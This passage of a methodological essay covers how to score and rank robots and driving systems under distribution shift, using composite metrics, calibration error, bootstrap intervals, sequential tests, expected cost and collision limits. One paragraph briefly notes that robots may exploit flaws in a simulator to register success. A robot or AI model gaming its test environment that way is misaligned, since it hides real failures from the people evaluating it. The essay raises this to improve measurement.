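| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |

Every system did worse under shift, and the harmonic mean fell by an average of 16.3%. A rule-based driver with full information about each scene scored 94.6 on the shifted routes, so they were possible to complete. Orion and TCP had the smallest relative losses but were among the three weakest systems on the shifted routes. PlanT 2.0 had the largest loss but still came second on those routes.

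*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later gave an even clearer example, with harmonic means for more systems on the same benchmark. Under shift, BevAD fell from 85.3 to 74.9, a loss of 12.2%, while TFv6 fell from 91.7 to 74.8, a loss of 18.4%. They did almost equally well under shift, so TFv6 looks less robust only because it drives better in familiar conditions. An operator who expects a mixture of familiar and shifted conditions would do better with TFv6.

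The average loss of 16.3% also combines shifts with very different effects. Gerstenecker and colleagues sort the scenarios into four types and focus on the four systems that did well on familiar routes. The table gives these systems' harmonic means on the shifted routes.

| Type of shift | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change from familiar routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
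| Irrelevant objects to ignore | 82.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 82.9 | −4% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to brake | 70.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 | 86.6 | −7% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles to steer around | 40.8 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 36.2 | −34% |
| Situations that need unfamiliar behaviour | 42.6 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 36.7 | −54% |

The average losses in the first two rows were small, but there were still clear failures. PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid roadworks that were outside its lane, and HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. All four systems were much worse at steering around unfamiliar objects. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact positions of objects, fell from 100 to 0 at a construction site when the testers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. In the group that needed unfamiliar behaviour, cars had to follow pedestrians in their lane or wait at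 a completely blocked road. SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs with pedestrians in its lane.

Ten of the 17 classes belong to the two types in which the systems lost little. A benchmark with more blocked roads and fewer distractions would report a larger average loss for the same systems. The mix can also change the winner. TransFuser++ has the best overall result, but PlanT 2.0 would overtake it if unfamiliar reasons to brake made up more than about 47% of the mix and the other types shared the rest equally. (This calculation averages the harmonic means directly, so the threshold is approximate.)

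HiP-AD has the lowest overall result of the four systems but the best worst case. Its lowest score in the table is 40.8, just above 40.4 for TransFuser++. The worst-case ranking depends on how finely the testers divide the shifts. In one class, where a wall across the road usually had a picture of a road on it, all four systems' scores fell from around 100 to 0, so a worst-case comparison by class would be a tie.

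The harmonic mean of success rate and driving score adds less information than one might expect from two metrics, because collisions and other infractions affect both. Under the Bench2Drive protocol, which Fail2Drive follows, any infraction makes a route a failure and lowers its driving score. Suppose a car finishes 100 routes and commits one infraction on each of 30. Its success rate is 70% whatever the infractions were. With the penalty factors from CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, its harmonic mean is 79.1 if it ran 30 red lights and 76.8 if it hit 30 pedestrians.

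The driving score must include something that the success rate leaves out. If infractions were the only penalty, every successful route would score 100, and the average driving score could not be lower than the success rate. But TCP has a driving score of 24.7 and a success rate of 39.1%. The most likely explanation is the penalty for driving slowly that one version of the Bench2Drive protocol applies.

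A large change in collisions can leave the harmonic mean almost unchanged. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added safety software to the driving system SparseDriveV2 and tested it on Fail2Drive in stages. The table averages results on familiar and shifted routes.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate | Harmonic mean | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 66.5 | 63.4% | 64.7 | 0.445 |
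| With a check that blocks unsafe plans | 69.1 | 60.0% | 64.2 | 0.095 |
| With better detection of objects as well | 76.0 | 74.0% | 75.0 | 0.050 |
| With planned ways around obstacles as well | 80.0 | 83.4% | 81.7 | 0.145 |

The check cut collisions by 79%, but the harmonic mean fell slightly because the car often failed the route when it stopped and found no other way forward. In the last stage, the harmonic mean rose by almost seven points while collisions nearly tripled, because the car now tried to pass obstacles instead of waiting behind them. The final version may well be the most useful, and it still collides far less than the original system. But a team that cares mainly about collisions would choose the previous version.

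### Effective weights under shift

Shift can change the effective weights of success and collisions, because it may widen the gaps between systems on one more than the other. For example, a team might compare two robots by the unweighted average of SR and 1 − CR, leaving out calibration.

| Robot | SR, familiar | CR, familiar | Score, familiar | SR, shifted | CR, shifted | Score, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
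| Brisk | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Gentle | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In familiar conditions, collisions account for two thirds of the combined differences, and Gentle ranks first. Under shift, the difference in collisions doubles but the difference in success grows tenfold, so collisions account for only 29% of the combined differences, and Brisk ranks first. To keep Gentle ahead under shift, the team would have to give collisions more than 2.5 times the weight of success. In familiar conditions, anything above half the weight of success was enough.

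Shift can also narrow the differences between systems. Among the four stronger systems in Fail2Drive, success rates spanned 14 percentage points on familiar routes but only 6 on shifted ones. All four scored zero on the routes with the wall, so those routes lowered every system's average without helping to separate them. A ranking based on an average over many shifts therefore depends most on the shifts where systems differ widely, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

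## How much of a difference in score is sampling error?

When each kind of shift is reported separately, each score is based on fewer episodes, so chance can explain more of the differences between scores. Fifty episodes give a rough success rate but little information about rare collisions, and with so few episodes, calibration usually looks worse than it is.

### No collisions in 50 episodes

Suppose a robot completes 50 independent episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

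(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

The true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of episodes, which gives 6% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, which raises the limit to 7.1%.)

| Episodes without a collision | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
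|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The cautious robot, with a true collision rate of 2%, has a 36% chance of completing 50 episodes without a collision. To show that a rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 episodes with no collisions, or 473 with one. This uncertainty barely affects the composite, since with equal weights, raising the collision rate from zero to 5.8% changes S by only 0.02.

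Success rates based on few trials also have a large sampling error. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers automatically, gives 95% intervals for results from ten trials. Five successes are compatible with a true success rate between 24% and 76%, and ten successes with a rate as low as 72%.

Comparing two robots takes even more data. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per robot. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The same calculation for collision rates of 2% and 4% gives about 1,140 episodes per robot, even though the second robot collides twice as often.

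### Why a perfectly calibrated robot has a calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between confidence and success rate across bins, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. A robot that always reports 50% confidence and has a 50% chance of success in each episode has a true calibration error of zero. But if a team divides 50 episodes into ten bins of five, breaking ties at random, no bin can have a success rate of exactly 0.5. The gap in each bin is 0.1 with probability 20/32, 0.3 with probability 10/32 and 0.5 with probability 2/32, so the measured ECE is 0.19 on average.

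| Episodes | Expected ECE, ten equal-count bins | Expected ECE, one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If the team ran 500 episodes in familiar conditions and 50 under shift, with ten bins each time, ECE would appear to triple and S would fall by about 0.04 with no change in the robot. The team can avoid this by repeatedly drawing 50 of the familiar episodes, averaging the resulting ECEs, and comparing that average with the ECE under shift.

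Equal sample sizes don't remove the problem completely. For a calibrated robot with constant confidence, N episodes and M equal-count bins, the expected ECE is roughly

0.8 · √(SR · (1 − SR) · M / N),

provided that each bin holds a reasonable number of episodes. With 500 episodes in ten bins, it is about 0.03 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.06 for one that succeeds half the time. A shift that lowers success from 90% to 50% can therefore raise ECE even if the robot adjusts its confidence perfectly.

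In the robot experiments described earlier, Zollo and Zemel split the 500 trials equally among 12 bins. At OpenVLA's success rate of 82.8% on the Spatial tasks, the formula gives an ECE of up to about 0.05 for a perfectly calibrated robot. Averaging over reworded instructions reduced the measured ECE on these tasks to 0.053, so most of what remained could be sampling error.

### Choosing bins and correcting the bias

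Using fewer bins reduces the bias from small samples but can hide real miscalibration, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) measured an image classifier's calibration error on 25,000 pictures. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They had enough data for the extra bins to reveal real errors, but with 50 robot episodes extra bins would mostly add noise.

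*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated classifiers with known calibration error. The estimates were most biased for perfectly calibrated classifiers. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, because the classifiers' confidence values clustered near 1 and left few examples in the lower equal-width bins. The robot that always reports 50% is an exception, because equal-width bins keep all its episodes together, while equal-count bins split identical reports for no benefit.

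Roelofs and colleagues also proposed choosing the largest number of bins for which the success rate never falls as confidence rises. Even with this method, they could reliably detect miscalibration with fewer than 500 examples only if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of ECE and one family of simulated classifiers, but few robot tests come close to 10,000 examples.

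Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction from weather forecasting for the squared calibration error:

Σₘ (nₘ / N) · [(SRₘ − confₘ)² − SRₘ · (1 − SRₘ) / (nₘ − 1)]

The second term in the brackets estimates how much of the squared gap comes from chance. For the robot that always reports 50%, with five episodes per bin, both terms average 0.05, so the corrected estimate averages zero. Individual estimates can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. A team should keep the negative values when averaging repeated tests, because replacing them with zero would bring back some of the bias.

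Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps and has no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new success rates around the observed rate in each bin and subtracting the resulting increase in ECE. This brought estimates closer to the true value in their image tests. But for the 50% robot with 500 episodes in ten bins, it would lower the expected ECE only from about 0.056 to 0.033, because the simulation starts from success rates that already contain chance errors.

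### An interval for the whole composite

To estimate the uncertainty of S, a team can use the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the recorded episodes:

1. Keep one record per episode, with the test condition, the outcome, any collision and the reported confidence. If two robots ran from the same starting situations, keep their records together as a pair.
2. Within each condition, draw as many records as the original test had, at random and with replacement. Some episodes will appear more than once and others not at all.
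3. Recalculate success, collisions and ECE from the drawn records, including the edges of the bins. If the score uses min-max scaling, recalculate the ranges too.
4. Recalculate every robot's score, the differences between robots and the ranking.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. Report the middle 95% of each difference, and how often each robot took each rank.

The team has to draw whole episodes because one episode can affect all three components. Suppose the bold robot, with a success rate (SR) of 0.80 and a collision rate (CR) of 0.12, runs 100 episodes, and the score is the plain average of SR and 1 − CR.

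| Assumption | 95% margin of error for the score |
|---|---|
| All collisions in failed episodes | ±0.066 |
| All collisions in successful episodes | ±0.046 |
| Success and collisions independent | ±0.051 |

In the first row, an unlucky run of crashes lowers both terms at once. In the second, a collision doesn't change success. The separate error bars for SR and CR are the same in all three rows, so no rule for adding them can give the correct error bar for the composite score in every row.

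Calibration adds another dependence, because a chance loss of success can lower or raise ECE just as a real loss does.

The cautious robot scored 0.81 and the bold robot 0.86. Suppose the cautious robot always reports a confidence of 0.75 and the bold robot 0.90, both are overconfident, and each collides only in episodes that fail. With 100 separate episodes each and a single confidence bin, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.05 runs from about −0.05 to 0.15. Each robot needs about 370 episodes before the margin of error falls below 0.05. Running both from the same starting situations can reduce the number of episodes needed, because a hard situation tends to lower both scores. If their episode results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, about 185 episodes each are enough.

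The bootstrap fails when a robot has no recorded collisions, which is common in safety tests. If there were none in 50 episodes, every bootstrap sample drawn from them will also have none, and the interval for the collision rate will run from zero to zero. The exact upper limit of 5.8% is the right figure to use instead.

Bootstrap intervals can also fail for ECE, because resampling adds a second round of chance errors to those already in the data and so can't remove the bias. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that these intervals contained the true value too rarely when calibration was good. They studied the root-mean-square version of ECE and derived an interval that allows for a true error of zero. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave a 90% interval of 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests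 miscalibration. Their own interval, 0 to 8.27%, is compatible with perfect calibration. An interval for S that uses resampled ECE is therefore only approximate, especially for a well-calibrated robot.

Ranks are also uncertain, because a tiny change in score can swap two nearly tied robots. A more conservative method uses the intervals for paired differences to bound each robot's rank. If two robots are clearly better than a given robot and one is clearly worse, that robot ranks somewhere between third and second from last. With many robots, the team has to widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. Seven equally good robots make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about one of those pairs would look different by chance.

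### Testing until the answer is clear

Robot trials are slow, so testers often want to stop as soon as one robot is clearly ahead. But running an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first positive result produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that controls this risk when comparing success rates. A team sets a maximum number of trials in advance and can stop earlier if the evidence is strong enough.

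Some losses under shift are large enough to detect in few trials. In one experiment, a robot that wiped up spills succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug and 28% with different ones. The sequential test STEP needed only 8 to 13 trials in each condition to detect the drop, depending on the maximum set in advance. In another experiment, a robot put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded 68% of the time when extra objects lay nearby in 20% of trials, and 59% when they did in 40%, but 100 trials of each condition were not enough to decide whether the difference was real. If those were the true rates, the team would have needed to allow for about 500 trials of each.

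STEP handles only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1 that each episode receives separately. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of episodes, it multiplies that value by

1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old robots' scores. The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier episodes. If the new robot is no better on average, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Testers can therefore check it after every pair and stop when it does. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with tests of a fixed size.

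ECE doesn't fit this method, because it depends on groups of episodes. The Brier score does fit. With Y = 1 for success, K = 1 for a collision and C for confidence, each episode can receive the score

r = w₁ · Y + w₂ · (1 − K) + w₃ · [1 − (C − Y)²].

The average of r is S with the Brier score in place of ECE. The test can then show that one robot has a higher average r, but the difference may come entirely from its higher success rate, while its collision rate remains uncertain.

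Simulation can supply more episodes, but running more of them doesn't reduce the simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, aiming for valid intervals for real-world performance.

### Repeated runs and repeated training

The same software can get different scores on the same routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that identical agents submitted repeatedly to the CARLA leaderboard differed by more than one driving-score point. Their own two entries scored 5.2 and 5.6. They had trained the second on about half the data, after removing frames that seemed redundant, and concluded that performance had improved slightly. But the 0.4-point gap could easily be chance. The result also doesn't establish that removing the data was harmless, since a real loss of half a point could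 have gone unnoticed.

Training is another source of variation. Developers usually start training from random settings, controlled by a number called a seed, and different seeds can produce models that behave differently. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots with five seeds per method and counted a method as safe if its average cost, a measure of safety violations, was within a set budget. For a hopping robot with a budget of 20, one method had a cost of 18 ± 14 and another had 33 ± 31 (95% intervals). Only the first counted as safe, but both intervals include the budget.

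Running more episodes with one trained model can't measure the variation between training seeds. Suppose a training method produces models with an average success rate of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. A team trains three models and tests each in 500 episodes. Treating the results as 1,500 independent episodes gives a standard error of 1.0 point, but the correct figure is about 3.1. Running unlimited episodes with the same three models would only reduce it to 2.9.

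A bootstrap that compares training methods should first draw trained models and then draw episodes for each one. With only three models it will still understate the uncertainty, so training more models is often a better use of computing time than running more episodes. When deciding whether one finished robot is safe to use, variation between training seeds doesn't matter, but variation between runs does. The bootstrap should then keep repeated runs on the same route together, because ten runs on one route give less information about unfamiliar roads than one run on each of ten routes.

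## When is one number defensible, and what should be reported with it?

A single score is defensible when every reasonable choice of weights gives the same ranking, or when the weights are real costs. Otherwise, a team can still choose between robots, but it should show readers the trade-off instead of settling it through the choice of weights.

### What a single score is good for

A manager who reads ten separate measures before choosing which robot to buy or release weighs them against each other in a way nobody else can see. A formula makes the weights explicit. A single score also makes it easier to track progress and communicate results briefly, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues note about indices of wellbeing. Yet the UN expert group that reported in 2026 on alternatives to GDP chose a set of separate indicators, a choice da Silva Vieira and colleagues link to the difficulty of combining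 such indicators without arbitrary weights.

Separate measures leave room for selective reporting. If a team compares two equally good robots on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference, which the team can then emphasize. Fixing a composite formula in advance prevents this, but so does fixing the list of measures. Zhong and colleagues chose their measures and comparison systems before running their tests, then reported that their full system's three-point lead in success over a simpler version was not statistically significant.

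Readers can also audit a published formula. The text of the paper by Liu and colleagues gives 0.32 as the best overall safety score of any AI agent they tested, but the main table lists 0.41 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their formula multiplies safety adherence by a weighted sum of the other components. With Gemini's averages from the table, it gives

0.77 × (0.70 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.42) ≈ 0.415,

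so the table is probably right. A reader can make this check only because the paper prints the components as well as the total.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing specified claims instead of seeking a model-wide safety score. It would keep safety and usefulness separate or plot one against the other. A safety conclusion would name the task, environment, hazard, software versions, amount of testing and remaining uncertainty, none of which "S = 0.86" includes. But a single number can be part of a specified claim, such as "in this warehouse, at these prices, robot A costs less per delivery than robot B".

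### When the weights don't matter

Zhong and colleagues compared several versions of a robot arm's control software, running 600 simulated episodes for each. One version ranks first however the composite score is weighted. In the full version, a learned model ranks possible movements and a fixed-rule shield blocks those that break physical limits.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
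| No ranking or shield | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The full version is best in every column, so it would rank first under any positive weights, but the weights would still determine how large its lead looks. The collision rates of 3% and 4% represent only about 18 and 24 collisions, so sampling error could explain the difference. The test therefore doesn't establish that the full version collides less often than the shield alone.

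Ranking only has a success rate four points higher than shield only, but its collision rate is also five points higher. On those two measures, ranking only scores better only if a collision counts for less than 0.8 successes. If nobody involved would defend a weight that low, a single number can still rank the two.

More generally, a team can check whether one robot stays ahead by asking the people affected for a range of acceptable trade-offs. The gap between two robots' values of S is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at the extreme combinations of weights. A robot that leads at all of those leads across the whole range. Suppose everyone agrees that a collision should offset between 3 and 10 successes, and that calibration should count no more than success. The cautious robot beats the bold one whenever w₂ exceeds 2·w₁ + 0.5·w₃. Its least favorable case in the agreed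 range is w₂ = 3·w₁ with w₃ = w₁. The threshold there is 2.5·w₁, which w₂ exceeds, so the cautious robot leads throughout the range.

The type of formula can matter as much as the weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten invented countries by 17 methods. One country was in the top three under 16 of them, and another was in the bottom three under all 17. But a country with good social results and the worst environmental results ranked anywhere from first to tenth. Even without the two methods that derive weights from the data, it ranked from sixth to tenth. A single number is therefore safer for systems that are good or bad at everything than for those that are good at some things and bad at others, such as the motionless robot.

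### Putting a cost on each outcome

A weighted score is also justified when the weights are costs that someone will actually bear, such as repairs, staff time and compensation. The team first sorts episodes into outcomes that can't overlap, then multiplies the probability p of each outcome by its cost c:

expected cost = p₁·c₁ + p₂·c₂ + p₃·c₃ + p₄·c₄ + p₅·c₅

The next table gives illustrative counts for the cautious and bold robots over 1,000 episodes each. A harmless failure has a cost of 1. The cost of a handover covers the person's time and any mistakes they make.

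| Outcome | Cost | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 0 | 592 | 740 |
| Success with collision | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| Failure with collision | 8 | 12 | 60 |
| Harmless failure | 1 | 388 | 140 |
| Handover to a person | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost per episode | | 0.51 | 0.80 |

At these prices, the cautious robot is cheaper than the bold one. The bold robot costs more than having a person do every delivery (0.60), and the motionless robot costs the most (1.00).

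This calculation requires knowing how many collisions happened in successful runs and how many in failed runs, not just the overall success and collision rates. The bold robot's cost would be 0.56 if all 120 of its collisions had happened in successful runs, and 1.04 if they had all happened in failed runs.

Expected cost has no separate term for calibration, but good confidence estimates lower it by improving decisions about when to hand over. Suppose each robot reports four levels of confidence, with 250 episodes at each.

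| Cautious: reported confidence | Actual success | Cost per episode | Bold: reported confidence | Actual success | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.61 |

An operator should hand over an episode if the average cost of attempting it would exceed 0.6. The bold robot's total cost of 800 comes to 4 per failure, so an episode with success probability C has an expected cost of roughly 4 · (1 − C), which exceeds 0.6 when C is below 0.85. If the operator uses the reported confidence uncorrected, only the last group falls below 0.85, and handing it over lowers the cost per episode from 0.80 to 0.55. If the team first corrects the confidence to match the actual success rates, the operator also hands over the third group,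 and the cost falls to 0.46. Miscalibration therefore adds about 0.08 per episode to this operator's cost.

The cautious robot's failures carry a smaller loss (1.27 each), so its cut-off is 0.53. Its reported confidence never falls that low, so the operator hands over nothing. After correction, the operator would hand over the last two groups, and the loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.45.

The cautious robot has the larger calibration error (0.15 against 0.10), but its operator loses less from miscalibration. Errors in the first two groups do no harm for either robot, because correcting them would not change any decision. Adding an ECE term to the expected cost would count the harmful errors twice and penalise the harmless ones.

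The ablation tests by Zhong and colleagues also suggest that ECE is a poor measure of practical harm. When they removed the part of training that rewards calibration, ECE for predicted collisions rose from 0.04 to 0.14, but the system's success fell by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. A plain average would count that 0.10 increase in ECE as much as a ten-point drop in success.

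Expected cost works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a fatal crash has a cost of 10,000 units. A robot that completes 1,000 episodes without one could still have a true rate of 0.3%, which would add 30 units to the expected cost of each episode. The total would then depend almost entirely on a crash rate that the test was too small to measure. A team needs separate evidence about such crashes, from incident records or tests designed to provoke them.

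### A profile, and what it rules out

Without agreed weights for combining the measures, the basic alternative is a component profile, which gives the count, denominator and interval for each measure under each kind of shift. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends keeping normal operation, natural shifts, rare hazards and deliberate attacks apart, and measuring calibration separately for hazardous situations. If 2% of episodes are dangerous and the robot's confidence is wrong by 0.9 in all of them, those episodes add only 0.018 to the overall ECE.

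*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and correct their own actions, proposes a profile with five parts: goal completion, quality of decisions, recovery from errors, physical execution and safety violations. It also defines "valid success", which counts a completed task only if the run was physically valid and met the safety conditions. Valid success is stricter than safe success because it excludes runs that depend on a flaw in the simulator and can include limits on force or speed. A low valid-success rate could mean the robot often fails, breaks safety rules or exploits the simulator. The survey therefore recommends reporting valid success alongside goal completion and violations.

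A Pareto comparison then removes every system that another one matches or beats on all components and clearly beats on at least one. The remaining systems form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires weighing trade-offs. Without the full version in the robot-arm test, the frontier among the other four systems in the table would contain just the shield-only and ranking-only systems. Random choice with the shield has fewer collisions than the ranking-only system, but it does worse than the shield-only system on every measure.

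Adding measures makes this method less decisive. For example, the full version rejects 14% of proposed movements, while the ranking-only version rejects none. If a team counts rejections as a drawback, the ranking-only version returns to the frontier despite having three times as many collisions.

### A collision limit, then success

A team that wants a ranking without weighting collisions against successes can set a limit on the collision rate and rank the systems that meet it by success. It should choose the limit before seeing the results, as *Towards Safe World Models* advises for acceptance thresholds, and state which conditions the limit covers. A system passes if the whole 95% interval for its collision rate is below the limit, fails if the whole interval is above it, and otherwise needs more testing.

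The cautious robot's 20 collisions in 1,000 episodes give an interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, so it passes a 5% limit but not yet a 3% limit. The bold robot's interval is 10.1% to 14.2%, so it fails both.

One objection is that setting a limit is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight, and that a limit also creates an abrupt cutoff. Under a simple 3% rule, 30 collisions in 1,000 episodes would pass and 31 would fail. Applying the limit to the intervals makes the cutoff less abrupt, because 19 or fewer collisions pass, 41 or more fail, and any number in between leads to further tests.

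Setting a collision limit is still a value judgement, but pedestrians or regulators can discuss it more easily than a weight of 0.56. They may not have to agree on the exact limit. At any limit between about 3.1% and 14.2%, only the cautious robot passes, so people who want 4% and people who want 10% would choose the same robot.

A limit can also rule out an option that might still rank first under a penalty. Zhong and colleagues use a separate rule to block dangerous movements when a robot chooses how to move, because a badly miscalibrated model can still rank one first, however large the penalty for a predicted collision. Likewise, in a ranking of robots, once a robot exceeds the collision limit, extra success can't offset its collisions.

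Systems that fail should stay on the published list. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that excluding them from a ranking encourages strategic failure, and a developer with a weak robot might well prefer being unranked to being ranked last. The list should also show the collision rates of systems that pass, since those rates don't affect the ranking.

### Safety at the same level of completion

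Comparing safety only where systems get a similar amount done also stops inactive systems from looking safe. Liu and colleagues select the tasks on which an agent reached a given level of completion, then average its safety adherence over those tasks. The table shows four agents that ran in the same software framework.

| Agent | Average completion | Safety, at least 20% complete | Safety, at least 50% complete | Safety, at least 80% complete |
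|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Gemini and Kimi complete about the same amount on average, but the gap in safety between them grows from 0.13 to 0.45 when only nearly finished tasks count. Kimi's average safety is therefore a poor guide to its safety on the tasks it nearly finishes. However, each agent has its own set of qualifying tasks, and Kimi's may be harder or fewer than Gemini's. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both nearly finished would be fairer.

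When success is yes or no, this method gives the share of successes that included a collision, which is 1.3% for the cautious robot (8 of 600) and 7.5% for the bold one (60 of 800). It leaves out collisions in failed episodes. If the robots' speed is adjustable, a better test is to slow the bold one until it also succeeds 60% of the time, then compare collisions across all episodes. If the bold robot then collided in only 1% of episodes, most of the original difference would have come from the speed setting.

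### Failures against the share attempted

If a person can take over, the useful comparison is how often a robot fails at each level of autonomy. The team sorts episodes from most to least confident and counts failures and collisions as it adds each one. These figures come from the same illustrative episodes as before.

| Share attempted | Cautious: failures | Cautious: collisions | Bold: failures | Bold: collisions |
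|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 (18%) | 1 (0.4%) | 15 (6%) | 8 (3.2%) |
| 50% | 125 (25%) | 4 (0.8%) | 45 (9%) | 25 (5.0%) |
| 75% | 245 (33%) | 10 (1.3%) | 105 (14%) | 60 (8.0%) |
| 100% | 400 (40%) | 20 (2.0%) | 200 (20%) | 120 (12.0%) |

The percentages are shares of attempted episodes. A robot that always reports the same confidence, like Y in the earlier handover example, would have roughly the same failure rate in every row.

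The bold robot fails less often than the cautious one at every level. But even when it attempts only the quarter of episodes where it is most confident of success, it collides more often than the cautious robot does across all episodes. Handing over the episodes where it has low confidence in success would therefore not bring it under a 3% collision limit. A separate estimate of collision risk might work better.

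### A sample report

All counts in this sample are illustrative.

Each robot attempted 1,000 simulated deliveries from the same starting situations, 250 under each of four shifts absent from its training. A collision is any contact with a person or object, and episodes continued after contact. Testers could judge every episode. The team chose the measures, weights and scaling limits before the test.

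| Result | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 600 of 1,000 (56.9% to 63.0%) | 800 of 1,000 (77.4% to 82.4%) |
| Episodes with a collision | 20 of 1,000 (1.3% to 3.1%) | 120 of 1,000 (10.1% to 14.2%) |
| Successes with a collision | 8 | 60 |
| Safe successes | 592 of 1,000 (56.1% to 62.2%) | 740 of 1,000 (71.2% to 76.6%) |
| Average confidence | 75% | 90% |
| ECE, four groups of 250 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
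| Plain average S | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The ranges are 95% intervals. With this many episodes and groups, a perfectly calibrated robot would have a measured ECE of about 0.02, so both robots are overconfident.

| Shift | Cautious: successes | Cautious: collisions | Bold: successes | Bold: collisions | Break-even price of a collision, in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 175 | 2 | 220 | 10 | 5.6 |
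| New layout | 160 | 3 | 210 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Wet floor | 145 | 5 | 195 | 35 | 1.7 |
| Faster pedestrians | 120 | 10 | 175 | 60 | 1.1 |
| All four | 600 | 20 | 800 | 120 | 2.0 |

The last column leaves out calibration. If a collision should offset more successes than the number shown, the cautious robot is the better choice for that shift.

S weights its three components equally and scales each between fixed limits of 0 and 1. The bold robot leads by 0.05, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.08 if all episodes are independent. The ranking reverses if collisions receive more than 56% of the weight and the other two components share the rest equally. It also reverses under equal weights if the upper scaling limit for collisions is 20% instead of 100%.

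These results do not establish:

- which robot is better for a buyer who hasn't decided whether a collision should offset more or fewer than two successes;
- that the cautious robot's true collision rate is below 3%, either overall or with faster pedestrians, where it collided in 10 of 250 episodes;
- how often either robot would injure someone, because the simulator did not record the force of contact;
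- how the robots would compare in a building with a different mix of these shifts, under a fifth kind of shift, or outside simulation;
- whether another robot trained by the same method would do as well, since the team tested only one trained version of each.
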